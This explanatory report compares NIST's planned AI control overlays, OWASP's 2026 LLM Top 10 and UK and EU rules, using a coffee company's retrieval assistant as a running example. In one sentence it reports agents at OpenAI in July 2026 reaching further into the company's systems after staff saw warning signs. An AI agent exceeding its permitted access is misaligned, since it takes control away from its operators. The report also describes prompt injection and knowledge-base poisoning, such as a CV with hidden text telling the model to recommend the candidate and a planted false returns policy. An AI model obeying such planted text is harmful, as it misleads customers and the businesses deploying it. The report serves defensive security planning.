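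An overlay adapts SP 800-53 controls to a particular technology or setting. In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) explain that an overlay can add, change or remove controls in a baseline and set values that the controls leave open. Earlier overlays covered industrial control systems and email.

US federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, and Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* says that procurement rules extend it to contractors. NIST says the AI overlays are optional. But the Mondaq article adds that NIST's security publications have often become part of what regulators expect, so an overlay could still end up in a contract.

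### What NIST had published by December 2026

NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI:

| Planned use | Published so far |
|---|---|
| Predictive AI, such as software that ranks job applicants | An outline with 11 sample controls |
| Generative AI assistants | A description |
| A single AI agent | A description |
| Several agents working together | A description |
| Security controls for AI developers | A description |

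The descriptions come from an August 2025 concept paper and the January 2026 outline. NIST first hoped to issue a draft for public comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In the outline, it moved that date to the end of June 2026 and planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. In early December 2026, the project's official page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed nothing newer than the outline. The project got its new name in October, after an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

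So no draft controls exist yet for the kind of system the coffee company is building. The description of the generative AI overlay mentions RAG over company documents, web pages or both, but according to Pillitteri and Vassilev's slides, the overlay covers assistants that an organisation's own staff use. An assistant that answers customers and searches reviews written by strangers fits that description only loosely.

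### Least privilege, from the catalogue to an AI system

Control AC-06 requires least privilege for users and the programs acting for them. The outline, NIST (2026), keeps that requirement and adds a discussion for predictive AI that extends least privilege to models, data pipelines and AI agents. The discussion suggests giving each training pipeline, each service that runs a model and each monitoring agent its own identity, and limiting service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computers.

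The coffee company would already meet this by giving the loading program and the weekly fault report their own accounts. NIST also expects the permissions of people and their agents to change over a system's life. A coding agent that needs write access to fix the loading program should lose that access when the work is done.

However, organisations need only "consider" assigning separate identities, so a company that considered it and kept one shared account could argue that it had followed the guidance. An auditor would have to rely on the general requirement instead.

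Configuration change control (CM-03) is one of 48 further controls that NIST may include but has not yet given any AI wording. NIST has drafted AI wording for a related control on analysing the impact of changes, where it warns that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior". NIST wrote this about predictive AI, but it is still a good reason to run stored questions through the assistant before Ben approves Ana's new refund limit.

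None of the 11 sample controls changes the catalogue's requirement. Ten only expand the discussion, and the other also fills in a blank by specifying that an organisation scans for vulnerabilities when it deploys the system and after significant changes to the model or pipeline. But six of the 11, including one on preventing data from being copied out, aren't in the baseline for moderate harm, which NIST assumes an organisation has already applied. A company could therefore have a fair amount of new work to do, even though none of the controls is new.

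### What other official documents ask for

NIST has finished one document for people who build models, SP 800-218A, which was published in July 2024 and adds AI practices to its general guidance on writing secure software. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it as identifying the security-critical parts of a model and good ways to protect them. The practices in SP 800-218A include protecting code, model parameters and configuration from unauthorised access and changes, and checking data for poisoning before using it to train, test or fine-tune a model. The coffee company's knowledge base isn't training data, so the data checks don't strictly cover it, but the team could use them anyway.

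Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, applies to companies that build or run AI systems as well as those that train models. Developers should keep a log of changes to system prompts and other settings, and separate their development environments using technical controls and least privilege. They should also document where training data came from, what the system is for and how it might fail. The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 is based on the code and keeps its 13 principles. Both documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but even the requirements apply only to companies that have chosen to follow the document or promised a customer that they will.

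*AI Data Security*, issued in May 2025 by US agencies with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, comes closest to addressing knowledge bases because it covers data used to operate AI systems as well as data used to train them. It recommends recording where data came from, checking hashes to detect changes, signing approved revisions, and restricting access according to how sensitive the data is. It also advises generally giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input, so an answer based on the managers' memo would be as confidential as the memo.

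The guidance also discusses data collected from the web. An attacker may buy an expired domain that appears on someone's list of useful pages and change its content. If whoever compiled the list also publishes a hash of each page, anyone who downloads a page later can detect the change. Hashes work for a fixed collection, but less well for the coffee company, which wants the latest version of a supplier's manual and needs another reason to trust it, such as the supplier's signature.

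| Asset | Main request | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Code and model files | Protect them from unauthorised access and changes (SP 800-218A) | No, unless a contract says so |
| Prompts and other settings | Log every change (UK code, EN 304 223) | No, unless a contract says so |
| Documentation | Record data sources, intended use and limits (UK code, EN 304 223) | No, unless a contract says so |
| Knowledge bases | Track origin, verify integrity, sign revisions and restrict access (*AI Data Security*) | No |

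### Binding duties in Europe

The EU AI Act creates binding security duties, but only for some companies. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article explicitly mentions poisoned training data. Planting a false document in a knowledge base would probably also count as an attempt to alter the system's outputs, even though the document isn't training data. These duties were due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

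Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. They can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which concentrates on preventing theft of the model's parameters, including by insiders. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company may show compliance in another way.

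Neither article covers the coffee company's assistant, which answers questions about refunds and repairs using a rented model. The company's firmest legal duty comes from the GDPR, the EU's older and more general data protection law, which requires it to secure customers' personal data appropriately. That data includes names in repair notes and any embeddings from which a thief could recover those names.

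A newer European reporting requirement also does not cover the assistant. It took effect in September 2026, and *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as "aimed elsewhere". Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers of products with digital parts must now report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The maker of an internet-connected coffee machine would have to report such a flaw, but a poisoned returns policy on the shop's website would not normally qualify.

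### How OWASP ranks the risks

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of ten leading risks to applications that use language models, which many developers will know better than any of the guidance above. OWASP (2026) describes the August 2026 edition as community-driven. The list has no legal force.

Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' votes. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that in 2026 the vote counted for 75% and recorded incidents for 25%. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and built classifiers to sort them. Of these records, 6,639 had enough information to classify.

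If each risk had a score out of ten from the vote, $V$, and another from the incidents, $D$, the weights would combine them like this:

$$S=0.75V+0.25D$$

In an invented example, voters give one risk a 9, but it scores only 2 for incidents because few have been recorded. A second risk gets 6 from voters and 9 for incidents. Their totals are 7.25 and 6.75, so the voters' choice stays ahead. Equal weights would give totals of 5.5 and 7.5, reversing the order. The project's leaders chose the uneven weights because they didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement.

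The choice matters most for prompt injection, which still ranks first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have dropped out of the top ten if only incidents had counted. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend against it so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if victims seldom noticed the attacks, companies kept them quiet, or attackers mostly used easier methods. Vulnerability databases also mainly record flaws in widely used products, so an attack on one company's own assistant would probably never appear.

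Excessive agency (giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs) rose from sixth to third, supported by both votes and incidents. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh because it ranked far higher in the incident record than in the votes.

### OWASP on vectors and embeddings

The entry closest to knowledge bases in OWASP's LLM Top 10, "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", fell from eighth to ninth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says the entry's scope didn't change. SC Media summarises the dangers as poisoned search results, extraction of information and poor separation of data. Attackers may be able to infer something about another tenant's documents even where authentication works.

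OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends databases that enforce permissions, strict separation between user groups, data only from trusted and verified sources, regular checks for poisoning, and retrieval logs that nobody can alter. This advice is sound, and most of it matches the protections that worked in the retrieval experiments. But it includes no test of whether a protection is good enough, so a company could buy a detector that raises 10,000 false alarms and still say that it checks for poisoning.

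The entry's example of poisoning is a CV like David C's, with hidden text telling the model to recommend the candidate. OWASP suggests validating every document before adding it and using software that detects hidden text. That software would miss a false returns period written in visible text.

The drop to ninth place is weak evidence that these problems have become less common, because the ranking is relative and other risks rose. If a planted review led the coffee company's assistant to promise a customer 90 days, whoever recorded the incident might well file it under misinformation, because they would see the false answer but not what caused it.

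### Do existing controls need small changes or additions?

Pillitteri and Vassilev say in their slides that the controls for AI "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". NIST's concept paper, quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), describes AI's risks as "distinct from traditional software". The two statements are compatible if old controls can deal with new risks. NIST has so far proceeded as if they mostly can, but it hasn't settled the matter, since the outline invites people to propose controls that aren't in SP 800-53.

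OWASP's main recommendation also supports using familiar controls. Its project leaders advise developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model, rather than try to build a model that nobody can fool. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told ReversingLabs that permissions determine what a fooled model may do, and a program can enforce permissions exactly even though the model is unpredictable. For example, the coffee company's payment program can refuse every refund above €200, whatever the model has read.

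Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with limiting the damage but doubts that more approvals and barriers will do it. He argues that a reviewer can inspect ordinary software before release, but an agent produces new behaviour each time it runs, which nobody can approve in advance. He wants systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. This is a fair criticism of trying to approve an agent's every move, but it is less persuasive against permissions, which don't depend on predicting what the agent will do. For example, an agent without write access can't alter the returns policy.

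Old controls suit AI less well when they depend on recognising bad input. One of NIST's samples recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as programs check for SQL injection. That can work for commands with a fixed syntax, and the sample covers predictive AI, where most inputs are numbers or form fields, but it would be a poor model for the generative AI overlay. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, told ReversingLabs that the community first thought careful developers could avoid prompt injection, as they can SQL injection, but that this proved false. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reached the same view in 2025.

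Poisoning has a similar problem. The catalogue's control on input validation, SI-10, works well when somebody can define a valid input, such as a date or a price above zero. "Returns within 90 days" is harder to validate, because it is valid English and a possible policy even if it's false. A company could satisfy the control by comparing the figure with its order system, but then nearly all the protection comes from the comparison, which the catalogue doesn't describe. Whether that comparison is a new control or a new discussion of an old one is partly a matter of labelling, but NIST would help companies by describing it, because "validate inputs" won't lead most of them to it.

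Incident response may need larger changes. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the report warns that traditional procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, partly because a system can do harm without anyone breaking into it and because agents may act faster than people can respond. NIST plans to revise its general incident-response guidance, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunction. The warning is based on what participants said, not on measured failures, but it fits OpenAI's experience in July 2026, when agents got further into the company's systems after staff had seen warning signs.

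### Does following the guidance prevent incidents?

None of these documents comes with a study comparing organisations that adopted it with similar ones that didn't. NIST's overlays can't have one because they don't exist yet. OWASP reported 10,000 downloads within 48 hours, but that only measures interest. OWASP's incident collection is a better basis than votes alone for deciding which risks deserve attention, but it doesn't establish whether the recommended protections would have prevented those incidents.

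The nearest evidence comes from ordinary security, where the UK government reports that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic certification scheme, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Companies that seek certification are probably more careful in other ways, so the scheme may account for only part of the difference. Its controls also deal with firewalls, updates and passwords, which would help against a stolen key but not against a false policy.

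A study of whether AI guidance improves security could not rely only on counting the incidents that companies detect. The UK code and OWASP's entry both recommend better logs, and a company that installs them may find three poisoned documents in its first month after years of finding none, which would make it appear less secure. Researchers could instead plant the same harmless false document in the knowledge bases of consenting companies, some following the guidance and some not, and measure how many assistants repeat it and how long it takes anyone to remove it.
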